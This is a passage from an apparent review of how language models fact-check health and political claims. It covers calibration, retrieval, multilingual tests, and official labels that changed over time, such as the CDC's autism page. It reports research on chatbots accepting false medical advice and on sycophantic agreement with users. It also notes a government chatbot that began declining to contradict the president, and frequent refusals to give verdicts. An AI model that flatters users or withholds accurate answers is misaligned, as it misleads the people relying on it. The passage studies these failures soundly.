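A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask it the same question many times and count the replies. If eight out of ten replies are "false", the agreement is 80%. The replies can differ because chatbots normally pick each word partly at random, to a degree that developers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero the replies hardly vary, so counting them adds little. Even at higher temperatures, agreement only measures consistency, and a model that learned a popular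 myth in training may repeat it every time.

A truthfulness rating of 50 is ambiguous, because the claim may be half true or the model may lack the information to judge it. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024) describes prompts that ask for two numbers. The model first writes an analysis and rates the claim's truthfulness, then rates its certainty on a separate scale of 0 to 100. In another version, the model receives its earlier analysis and rating and judges how certain that answer is. The first prompt calls the second number an "uncertainty score" even though 100 means completely certain, so anyone reusing these prompts should check whether a high score means certainty or uncertainty.

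### GPT-4's truthfulness ratings

*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these methods on GPT-4. Its rating prompt asked for a "truthfulness" score from 0 ("definitively false") to 100 ("definitively true"), with no explanation. This wording mixes two kinds of score, since "truthfulness" suggests a degree of truth and "definitively" suggests certainty.

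On LIAR, the set of older PolitiFact claims, treating every claim that GPT-4 rated below 50 as false was 64.9% accurate. Asking for a direct verdict did slightly better, at 66.5%. The best threshold was 71, which raised accuracy to 68.2%, so GPT-4's ratings were too high by PolitiFact's standards. The best classifier trained on LIAR reached 66.7%.

Pelrine and colleagues then collected 1,957 newer PolitiFact statements, nearly all dated after the period GPT-4's training data mainly covered. GPT-4's direct verdicts were 81.2% accurate, and its ratings split at 50 were 71.3% accurate. Both were less accurate than always answering "false", which would be right about 85% of the time if the lowest three of PolitiFact's six grades count as false. On macro-F1, direct verdicts scored 68.8%, compared with 46% for always answering "false".

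Letting the model abstain helped most. When the prompt allowed GPT-4 to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain, it did so for 906 statements and was right on 92.3% of the others. Annotators had found 658 of the 906 hard or impossible to judge without more context, so most of the abstentions were reasonable. But on LIAR, GPT-4 gave a verdict on only about a quarter of the claims with the same prompt.

The ratings could not be read directly as probabilities, so Pelrine and colleagues first adjusted them with Platt's method, which converts scores into probabilities using an S-shaped curve fitted to labelled claims. They then measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual share. The error was 5.9%, so an adjusted probability of 80% would typically be off by about 6 points. This figure does not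 apply to the raw ratings. SqueezeBERT, a small trained classifier, appeared even better calibrated.

An adjustment made for one version of a model may not work for the next. With the same prompt, the accuracy of GPT-4's direct verdicts on the LIAR dataset fell from 66.5% in the March 2023 version to 56.0% in the June version.

Newer models may need less correction. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked four models to state their confidence when judging pregnancy advice from TikTok, and found them generally well calibrated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and its medical model MedGemma had the lowest calibration errors, although MedGemma was right on only 80% of single claims.

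### COVID-19 claims with and without retrieved papers

In *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much GPT-4's fact-checking improves with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches documents before answering. They compared GPT-4 without search to four versions that first searched the abstracts of 126,984 COVID-19 papers published between January 2020 and January 2024.

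The search program cuts each abstract into overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. It converts the claim in the same way and picks pieces with vectors similar to the claim's, avoiding pieces that repeat each other. GPT-4 then reads the claim and these pieces, gives a verdict, and names the title and author of its source. The prompt includes an instruction to say so if it does not know.

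| Version | How it finds and checks evidence | Accuracy: real claims | Accuracy: synthetic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | No search | 85.6% | 96.0% |
| Naïve RAG | One search of the abstracts | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| LOTR-RAG | Adds a second search method based on a biomedical language model | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Corrective RAG | GPT-4 grades the passages, replaces irrelevant ones through a web search and checks the answer | 97.2% | 97.8% |
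| Self-RAG | GPT-4 grades the passages, rewords the claim if they are irrelevant and checks the answer | 97.3% | 97.8% |

Each test set had 500 claims, half of them true. The real claims, such as "Avocado and mint tea cure coronavirus", came from social media and news outlets through Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site. GPT-4 wrote the synthetic claims from the papers that the search covered.

On the real claims, even the simplest search reduced GPT-4's wrong answers from 72 to 27. The sensitivity (recall) reported for GPT-4 alone, 89.4%, does not fit its other scores, so the breakdown here uses 80.8%, which fits all of them. GPT-4 alone made one type of error 48 times and the other 24 times, and the simplest search reduced these to 20 and 7.

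The paper does not make clear which of these errors are false alarms and which are misses, and this affects how far a flag can be trusted in use. If 5% of posts were false and the 7 errors were the false alarms, 63% of the posts flagged by the simplest search version would be false. If the 20 errors were the false alarms, only 39% would be.

The synthetic claims are a weaker test because GPT-4 wrote them itself, including the false ones, and the collection contained the papers they were based on. Searching led to correct verdicts on only six more of the 500 claims, or nine with the better versions.

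Two of the accuracies for real claims, 95.1% and 97.3%, cannot be based on all 500 of them, because each claim is worth 0.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues probably left out some replies that contained no clear verdict. They give examples of such replies, in which the system found no relevant paper or reported conflicting ones. If they excluded these replies, fewer of the 500 claims received a correct verdict than the percentages suggest.

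Some of these supposed failures are good answers. One claim, labelled true, was that treatment with hydroxychloroquine alone is associated with a higher risk of death. Corrective RAG found one study that suggested lower mortality and two documents that suggested the opposite, so it described the evidence as mixed, an answer for which the test had no label. By contrast, the simplest search version answered "true" to the claim that hydroxychloroquine is neither safe nor effective against COVID-19, but its explanation that studies had produced varying results hardly supports that verdict.

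Li and colleagues also say that the two most elaborate versions gave more detailed and accurate explanations, but they report no systematic check that the cited papers support those explanations. In their table of examples, corrective RAG's reply to a claim about pangolins is about whether there will be another wave of infections. This may be a copying error, but it leaves one fewer example for judging the explanations.

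Corrective RAG may have copied some verdicts, because it could search the live web, where fact-checks of well-known COVID-19 myths are easy to find. But copying cannot explain most of the improvement, because self-RAG searched only the abstracts and did equally well. Every version cost less than $0.08 per claim, so checking the 18,000 daily claims in the earlier Twitter example would cost less than $1,440 a day.

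### When the evidence contains the verdict

Retrieval looks less dependable in a larger test on political claims. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate PolitiFact claims on the site's six-grade scale, with "not enough information" (NEI) as an additional option. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. The main comparison used 6,137 claims.

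Without web search, the standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 10% to 30%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, scored about 6 points higher on average, though one scored lower than its standard counterpart. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 50 points and GPT-4o mini's by 35, but it lowered the Gemini models' scores. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, while the two Gemini search models included a link in only 14 answers combined.

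The models did best when DeVerna and colleagues gave them summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. GPT-4o's macro-F1 reached 90%, and the average improvement across models was 233%. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results for 96% of claims, so a model could usually get the grade right by finding the matching summary and copying the verdict.

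DeVerna and colleagues' experiment does not separate reasoning about evidence from copying a verdict, so it can't establish their conclusion that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it. Pelrine and colleagues had separated the two in 2023 by removing the final verdict from PolitiFact articles. GPT-4's macro-F1 on true-or-false verdicts was at most 68.8% without the article, 90.7% with the article but not its final verdict, and 98.6% with the full article. Most of the gain therefore came from the rest of the article, although an article written to justify a verdict will usually make that verdict obvious.

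High scores here are evidence that chatbots can match repeated claims to existing fact-checks, but not that they can judge a new rumour. Scores on MultiFC have the same limitation because of its leaked evidence.

Sorting claims into six grades is much harder than sorting them into two, so the low scores from memory also do not mean that GPT-4o would do much worse than the 85.6% that GPT-4 achieved on COVID-19 claims. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims with two labels, but with six its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47%, depending on the grade.

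### One claim or a whole video

Most tests use claims that somebody has already picked out, but people on social media more often want to know whether a whole post or video is reliable. Balloli and colleagues compared the two tasks using 336 TikTok videos found by searching for 56 questions about pregnancy and the period after birth. Clinicians marked the medically relevant passages in the transcripts and judged whether each was accurate and whether it was harmful. The dataset contains 409 passages on which at least two clinicians agreed.

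The models then judged either one passage, with the rest of the transcript as context, or the whole video. The bottom row shows the result of calling everything accurate, calculated from the share of each label in the dataset.

| Model | Accuracy on one passage | Accuracy on a whole video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 80.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.2% | 67.7% |
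| Qwen3-14B | 77.2% | 66.9% |
| Always "accurate" | 69.9% | 59.4% |

Balloli and colleagues report a gap of about 15% between the tasks for all models. Three models showed a relative decline of roughly that size, but Gemini's accuracy fell by only 3 points. Always giving the same answer also does about 10 points worse on videos, since a single inaccurate passage can make a whole video inaccurate. If the tested videos had the same mix of labels as the dataset, the three weaker models beat that constant answer by 7 to 10 points on both tasks, and Gemini's lead over it grew from 17 points to 25. Much of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the mix of labels rather than the difficulty of finding a false claim in a long transcript.

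Qwen models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters performed about equally well. In a test on 30 items, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash access to Google Search did not change its accuracy on single passages and lowered its accuracy on videos by 3.7 points, or about one video.

The test also leaves out some hard cases, because the dataset excludes passages the clinicians could not agree on. For example, two clinicians disagreed about whether hot baths are dangerous during pregnancy.

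### False advice in hospital notes

A model may also be more likely to accept a false claim in one kind of document than in another. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, summarised in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. They used three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation, 140 pieces of misinformation from social media, and short clinical scenarios written for the study. They asked the models whether each text contained incorrect or made-up medical information.

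The summary and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* both report that the study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. But Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

With neutral wording, the models accepted the falsehood in nearly a third of all cases, and in close to half of those involving discharge notes. Several models accepted a note's advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. The models accepted misinformation from social media much less often. Particle News' *Lancet study finds popular chatbots endorse harmful medical myths when phrased clinically* gives the rates as about 46% for clinical language and 9% for casual language.

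The notes and the posts contained different falsehoods, although Particle News describes the comparison as one of the same misinformation in two styles. Many of the posts repeated common rumours, which fact-checkers have probably refuted online. The false advice in the notes was new and sometimes close to plausible, such as avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how familiar the claims were. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, says in the press release that the wording of a claim affects these models more than whether it is correct. Showing that would require putting each falsehood into both kinds of text.

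Another part of the study did keep the content the same and changed only the argument attached to it. Saying that many people believe a claim lowered acceptance from about a third to about an eighth. Attributing the claim to an authority raised acceptance, as did a slippery-slope argument, which warns that one step will lead to disaster. The models may have learned that "everyone knows" often introduces a myth and that a doctor's recommendation is usually sound.

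Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. There were exceptions, and the model most resistant to false claims in practice was mid-sized. These rates don't measure how often models rejected true claims, and one model's rate was very low only because it did not answer in the required format.

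### Users who already believe the myth

A user's opinion may also influence the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) treats it as a conflict between two training aims, honesty and helpfulness. A model may have learned the correct medical fact and still produce false information because the user asked for it.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) presented GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with 11 vaccine myths from a list by Germany's public health institute. They framed each myth in two ways. A "curious skeptic" asked whether the myth was true, while a "convinced believer" said that clear evidence and expert consensus supported it and asked the model to compile that evidence.

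Two medical experts, who did not know which model had written which reply, judged that all 66 replies refuted the myth. They gave the replies a median score of 4.5 out of 5 for scientific accuracy for both kinds of prompt. But the replies to believers were harder to read. Claude's averaged 21 on the Flesch scale, where a score of 30 or below means the text is very difficult and suited to university graduates.

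Reis and colleagues all work for Pfizer, a vaccine manufacturer. The blind ratings offer some protection against bias, and anyone can repeat the test, but it was small and fairly easy. None of the 66 replies failed, but even if they were independent, a true failure rate of 4% could produce that result. The myths were short and widely refuted, and the researchers did not test what happens when the user argues back. Because the test included only false claims, it could not show whether the models would wrongly contradict a user who was right, for instance about a rare but real side effect. Reis and colleagues report prompting GPT-5 in July 2025, but OpenAI released it that August, so the date or the model name is probably wrong.

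### Answering health questions is a different task

People often ask chatbots for advice without stating a claim to check. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of US adults used AI for health information or advice as of March 2026. It describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet, consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what the chatbot wrote. A test of how well models judge claims would not measure this risk, because nobody submitted the chatbot's advice for checking.

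Tests of medical knowledge do not show whether a model will contradict a false statement. The largest recent test on vaccines is VaxEval, from *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,886 multiple-choice questions cover 14 vaccines in English, Spanish and Chinese. The correct answer is always among the options, which makes the task easier than judging a claim on its own.

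Chen and colleagues tested 13 models. The newest, including GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and Grok-3, date from early 2025. GPT-4o scored highest (90.3%), just ahead of Llama 4 Maverick (90.2%), and GPT-3.5 scored lowest (77.9%). The models correctly answered 93.0% of questions about misconceptions but 82.5% of those about dosing and recommendations. They also did better on influenza vaccines (90.5%) than on dengue vaccines (76.4%).

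This pattern suggests that tests consisting of popular myths, such as the one by Reis and colleagues, overstate what models know. Patients might also act on the errors. In a sample of 150 wrong answers, about half were too general, and most of the others broke a specific rule, such as one on dose intervals, age limits or who should not have the vaccine. One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 and over, who needed three. Another failed to recognise that pregnant women should not receive a certain live vaccine.

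Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, tested newer models in March 2026 using the free web versions of four chatbots without logging in. They asked 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish, taken from a vaccine information site run by Polish public health institutions. Gemini 3 answered 88 correctly, DeepSeek-V3.2 87, Microsoft's Copilot 83 and ChatGPT-5.3 77.

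Copilot was running on ChatGPT-5.3, so its six-question lead over ChatGPT came from differences between the products or from chance. All four models gave a wrong answer to the same question about the chickenpox vaccine. ChatGPT and Copilot also got a question wrong about whether the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines causes long-term side effects, a common subject of misinformation. Some questions were about Polish rules, such as how mandatory vaccinations differ from recommended ones, so a wrong answer did not always mean a gap in medical knowledge.

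### Differences between languages

In their 2026 article, DeVerna and colleagues warn that chatbots' health answers are substantially less accurate and less consistent in other languages than in English. VaxEval seems to support this, with average accuracies of 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. But the averages combine three kinds of prompt, and the results for each look different:

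| Prompt | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| With a few worked examples | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| With an instruction to reason step by step | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |

With the first two prompts, the models did better in Spanish than in English. The Spanish average is lower only because accuracy fell by 20 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy in the other languages hardly changed, so the drop looks more like a technical problem, such as answers in an unexpected format, than a lack of knowledge.

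The questions also differed between languages. Chen and colleagues put 100 matched questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found no significant difference between English and Chinese. The few discrepancies were mainly about safety and dosing.

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found larger differences between languages when they tested five models on 61,514 claims from real fact-checks in 30 languages. They analysed errors in detail only for GPT-3.5, which was wrong on 49.9% of Serbian claims, 46% of Arabic and 41.9% of Polish, but only 17.1% of German and 12.5% of Dutch. It was wrong on 21.9% of health claims and 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment.

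These gaps reflect differences in content as well as language, since fact-checkers in each country choose different claims. A model that tends to answer "false" will score well in a language where almost all the claims fact-checkers cover are false.

Translating the same claims avoids this problem. Native speakers translated Pelrine and colleagues' newer PolitiFact statements into French. GPT-4's direct verdicts were about as accurate in French (80.5%) as in English (81.2%), but their macro-F1 was lower (61.8% compared with 68.8%). With the rating prompt, GPT-4 refused to rate 107 of the French statements but only one of the English ones.

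Refusals also complicate the comparison between models in the study by Saju and colleagues. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, but this excludes the 43% of claims on which it gave no verdict. Of all the claims, it judged about 42% correctly and 15% wrongly, while GPT-3.5 judged 58% correctly and 25% wrongly. GPT-4o is the better choice if a person will check the claims it doesn't judge, but many languages have few fact-checkers to do that.

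## Claims whose official verdict changed

Every accuracy figure so far compares a system's verdicts with labels assigned on a particular date. A label can go out of date because the world changes, as when the first vaccine arrives, or because researchers learn more about facts that haven't changed. An institution can also change its position without any new evidence. These cases need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

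### Labels from March 2020

The labels in the scientific test set for the perplexity method came from the WHO, the CDC and Medical News Today. Lee and colleagues explain in a footnote to their 2021 paper that they collected the data in March 2020 and that "the veracity may have been updated as the time evolved". They released the original labels anyway so later researchers could compare results.

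One claim labelled true was that there was currently no vaccine and no specific antiviral medicine for COVID-19. The label was correct in March 2020, and the word "currently" ties the claim to that date, but the same statement was false by the end of the year. US regulators authorised the antiviral remdesivir for emergency use in May, and British and American regulators authorised their first vaccines in December.

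Other claims depend on their date even though they contain no such word. Lee and colleagues retrieved evidence against the post about the virus reaching Mississippi. That evidence described the situation on 3 March, and the state announced its first case eight days later.

The claim that COVID-19 spreads mainly through respiratory droplets was also labelled true. Since then, knowledge of how the virus spreads has changed more than the virus itself. The WHO told the public in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, but during 2021 both the WHO and the CDC began to list inhaling small airborne particles among the ways people catch it. One of the sentences that Lee and colleagues retrieved as evidence already mentioned possible airborne spread, for example during some hospital procedures. In 2024 the WHO adopted a single term for infectious particles of all sizes. Neither "true" nor "false"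 now fits the claim well, because the answer depends partly on how large a particle must be to count as a droplet.

Lee and colleagues labelled some unverifiable myths false, including the claim that the virus would die off in the spring. That claim did turn out to be false, although nobody could have known it in March. Health agencies were also warning that standing in the sun would not protect people, but the test set has the shorter claim "Sunlight actually can kill the novel COVID-19", which turned out to be true. Laboratory experiments published later in 2020 found that simulated sunlight inactivates the virus on surfaces within minutes.

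| Claim (shortened) | Label in 2020 | Perplexity | Verdict on later knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no vaccine or specific antiviral | true | 8.4 | false |
| COVID-19 spreads mainly through droplets | true | 5.8 | disputed |
| Sunlight can kill the virus | false | 385.0 | true on surfaces, in the laboratory |

The perplexity scores match the 2020 labels on all three claims at every threshold that Lee and colleagues used. A system with up-to-date evidence would contradict at least the first label, and the test would count its correct answer as an error.

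These three claims make up 11% of the 27 whose scores Lee and colleagues published. The 27 are not a random sample, so the share in the whole set could be higher or lower. Even a few changed labels can affect the comparison between methods, because VerT5erini beat the perplexity method on this set by only four claims out of 142.

Lee and colleagues replaced "false" with "unsupported" in 2021. This suits the unverifiable myths but does nothing for a claim that events have overtaken.

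### The laboratory-origin claim

The test set also labels as true the claim that the source of the coronavirus is unknown. Less than a year later, Facebook announced that it would remove, as false, claims that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It made the announcement on 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, in an addition to a 2020 company post (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*). On 26 May 2021, it stopped removing these claims "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

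The test label and Facebook's rule don't strictly contradict each other, because scientists might be able to tell from a virus's genome that nobody engineered it, even if they don't know which animal it came from.

Facebook attributed the reversal to ongoing investigations, not to any findings. On the same day, President Biden announced that US intelligence agencies had 90 days to report on the virus's origin. *Facebook Won't Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made*, an Associated Press story carried by WTTW News, describes rising pressure worldwide for an investigation. The reversal seems to reflect a label that was too confident from the start more than a change in the evidence. PolitiFact made a similar correction that month, withdrawing a September 2020 fact-check that had given the claim of a laboratory-made virus its lowest grade and describing the claim as unsupported and in dispute.

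Much of the confusion comes from treating several claims as one. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) describes the old policy as a ban on posts suggesting that the virus came from a laboratory. That is broader than Facebook's own wording, because a natural virus could have escaped from a laboratory studying it.

Official assessments of the two claims differ a good deal. In a 2023 report, nearly all US intelligence agencies judged that the virus was not genetically engineered, and all judged that it was not developed as a weapon. They disagreed about a laboratory accident. The FBI and the Department of Energy thought an accident more likely than natural spread from animals, while several other agencies thought the opposite. In January 2025, the CIA also judged an accident more likely, with low confidence. That April, the White House put up a web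 page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data the group had requested.

The claim that Facebook named in its policy is still probably false, while the broader claim is unsettled. A classifier that judges wording would have trouble distinguishing the two, because posts making them use mostly the same words.

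Facebook could change its rule in a day, but a classifier trained on posts removed that spring would keep flagging the claim until someone retrained it. In a dataset built from the removals, the same post would be labelled false on 25 May and have no label on 27 May, and the missing label would not mean the post was true. Under the February rules, fact-checkers could still review and rate claims that Facebook did not remove.

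### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the CDC told parents that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. An earlier version of its page *Autism and Vaccines* also said that no link had been found between autism and any vaccine ingredient. The agency rewrote the page on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*.

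In the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC says the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" lacks an evidence base because research has not ruled out that infant vaccines play a role. It attributes the change to a law requiring federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed up with an asterisk and a note explaining that it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

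Choi and Weixel (2025) report in The Hill that the new text closely matches the views of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long promoted the idea of a link. Kennedy personally ordered the change, according to an article that POZ republished, and nobody asked the CDC's developmental disability group for input.

Part of the CDC's argument is sound. Calling a claim false requires evidence against it. The statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" covers every vaccine, but researchers have not studied all of them equally. The agency cites reviews from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

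But all four reviews already existed when the CDC was still telling parents there was no link. Fierce Biotech's *CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence* makes the same point in its title. Hardly any claim of safety could meet the standard anyway, since no study can rule out an arbitrarily small effect.

The agency applies that standard unevenly. It acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence of no association between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, but discounts the underlying studies because they are observational and cannot prove causation. Yet it presents the parallel rise in autism diagnoses and infant vaccinations, which is much weaker evidence, as a reason for further study.

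The CDC also says that, for each of the seven vaccines recommended in the first year of life, no studies support the claim that it does not cause autism. But it cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from vaccines containing aluminium. According to the CDC, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough contains the most aluminium of the infant vaccines, so the study is relevant evidence against a link.

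The CDC instead highlights a result in the study's supplement, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. Isolated results like this can easily arise by chance. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons where no real effect exists, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Scientific and medical bodies rejected the new text. The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that more than 40 studies with over 5.6 million participants had found no link (Kekatos, 2025, *CDC webpage says link between autism and vaccines has been ignored*). In a joint response, autism and disability organizations called the CDC's new statement false (AUCD, 2025, *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page*). Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation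 pointed out that health agencies in comparable countries had kept the old position (Koda, *What parents should know about autism and vaccines*). A WHO review in 2025 also found no link, according to Newsroom America's *Voices for Vaccines Counters Claims on Vaccine Doses, Hepatitis B Studies* (2026). Four days after the change, Larson (2025), a scientist with a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, formally asked the government to correct the page and take it down.

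In July 2026 the government replaced one note on the CDC's page with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but left the rest unchanged, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). The page still cited a recently retracted study linking vaccines and autism (NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*). By August, Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link, as Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*.

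### What the new page does to a fact-checker

A system checking the claim "vaccines cause autism" might search trusted websites, including the CDC's, for evidence. Before the CDC changed its page in November 2025, nearly any sentence the system picked from it would have led to the verdict "refuted". The November 2025 version could lead to any of three verdicts, depending on which sentence the system picked.

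| Sentence on the new page | Likely verdict on "vaccines cause autism" |
|---|---|
| "Vaccines do not cause Autism" | refuted |
| "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism" | NEI |
| "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities" | supported |

The result would depend on which sentence best matched the claim. A large model that read the whole page might do better, but if it relied only on that page, its best answer would be NEI. According to the article in POZ, Angela Rasmussen, a virologist and journal editor, expects people to cite the page as evidence. Software that ranks sources by official status would also cite it. The search might also find the old text, because AUCD, a disability network, hosts a copy.

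In September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that depends on such pages, and promised answers "only from official government sources". In Gounder (2026), *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, a CBS News medical correspondent reports asking it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects and getting some right answers and some wrong ones. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

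AFP's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first cited federal assessments to contradict the president's claims about fraud in the 2020 election. A day later it declined to answer the same question, though it still contradicted a claim about inflation. AFP could not establish whether anyone had changed the chatbot's settings. The example is not about health, but it shows that a test of such a chatbot may be out of date the next day.

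Others have put vaccine questions to ChatGPT. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* reports that GPT-4's answer, before the CDC's change, was that there was no credible scientific evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. In October 2026, a University of Pennsylvania research centre described the questions it had asked about the measles vaccine (Ross, 2026, *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*).

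Comparing answers from before and after November 2025 would not isolate the effect of the CDC's page, because OpenAI replaced its models in the meantime. A better experiment would give one unchanged model the old page in half the trials and the new page in the other half, then repeat the test with other health agencies' pages added. Researchers do not appear to have published such an experiment. It would be cheap to run and would show how much one agency can change a chatbot's verdict by editing its website.

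### How much accuracy ageing costs

Few studies measure ageing directly, and comparisons that appear to measure it also reflect other effects. Kolluri and colleagues' best classifier scored 2 points lower on their second test set, but that set includes the period covered by the first and draws on different outlets, so the drop is weak evidence about ageing. GPT-4's accuracy on LIAR fell between two versions in 2023, but only the model had changed, not the claims or labels.

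A cleaner method would be to have experts relabel the same claims every year and score an unchanged system against each set of labels. A simple formula gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose there are only two verdicts, a system agrees with the old labels at a rate *A*, and a share *c* of the labels has since reversed. If the reversals are unrelated to the system's errors, then

accuracy on the new labels = *A* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *A*) × *c*.

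If *A* is 95% and *c* is 5%, accuracy falls to 90.5%. It may fall further for a classifier trained on the old labels, because the classifier is especially likely to repeat the labels that have reversed.

A small average loss can still hide a serious failure. Most claims in a health dataset, such as those about antibiotics and viruses, will keep their labels for decades, but the ones that change tend to be about what people are asking most at the time, such as how a new disease spreads or whether a vaccine exists.

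### Remedies

Developers can protect a system against outdated labels in several ways, but none works for every kind of change.

| Remedy | The world changed (first vaccine) | The evidence changed (droplets) | The institution changed (autism page) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated labels | explain the conflict | explain the conflict | record both versions without settling which is right |
| Newest documents | solve the problem | help once new studies appear | spread the new error |
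| Several sources | help if they are current | fail if all share the old view | expose the outlier |
| "Unsettled" verdict | unsuitable | suitable | misleading |

Dating each label is the easiest remedy and should be standard. Researchers can then test a system on the documents available on that date, so that "there is no vaccine" counts as true for March 2020. This works less well for chatbots, which may have learned about later events in training. The documents also need dates, or a search may return an old copy of a page as if it were current.

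Retrieving the newest documents suits the vaccine claim but not the CDC's autism page. A developer could allow a verdict to change only on the basis of a study published since the previous verdict. That rule would have let the droplet verdict change as new research appeared, but would have held back the CDC's change until a person had reviewed it.

Using several sources helps only if they are independent. If three sources are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right 97.2% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority is still right only 90% of the time. Health agencies read the same studies and often repeat each other's advice, so their agreement on droplets in March 2020 was weaker evidence than it looked. Their disagreement in 2025 was more informative, because one agency had changed its position although the research had not changed.

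An "unsettled" verdict would have suited the laboratory accident claim throughout. However, if disagreement between institutions is enough for that verdict, a single government can make any well-studied question look open by editing a web page. The verdict should instead depend on disagreement between studies, which is harder to detect and usually requires an expert.

### Authority as ground truth

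Developers still have good reasons to take labels from health agencies. Without them, developers would often rely on their own opinions, and few software developers can assess a clinical trial. Agencies employ people who can, and they publish their verdicts, so anyone can check that a developer copied them correctly.

When a system is scored against an agency's verdicts, accuracy means agreement with the agency, and the system loses marks for being right when the agency is wrong. Platforms that enforce such verdicts have the same problem. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* describes a rule of removing claims during health emergencies when public health authorities conclude that they are false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. The rule works only while the authorities agree, and they no longer agree about the claim that vaccines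 cause autism, which was on Facebook's February 2021 list of claims to remove. The WHO treats that claim as false, but the CDC no longer does.

It is more defensible to treat an agency's statement as evidence and weigh it by how the agency reached it. The CDC's November 2025 rewrite would carry little weight, because it relied on old reviews, bypassed the agency's own specialists and contradicted comparable agencies abroad. Someone still has to make that judgment, and a developer who overrules a national health agency will be accused of bias. However, copying the agency is also a choice, and since the rewrite it can no longer be presented as neutral.

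## What AI verdicts do to the people who read them

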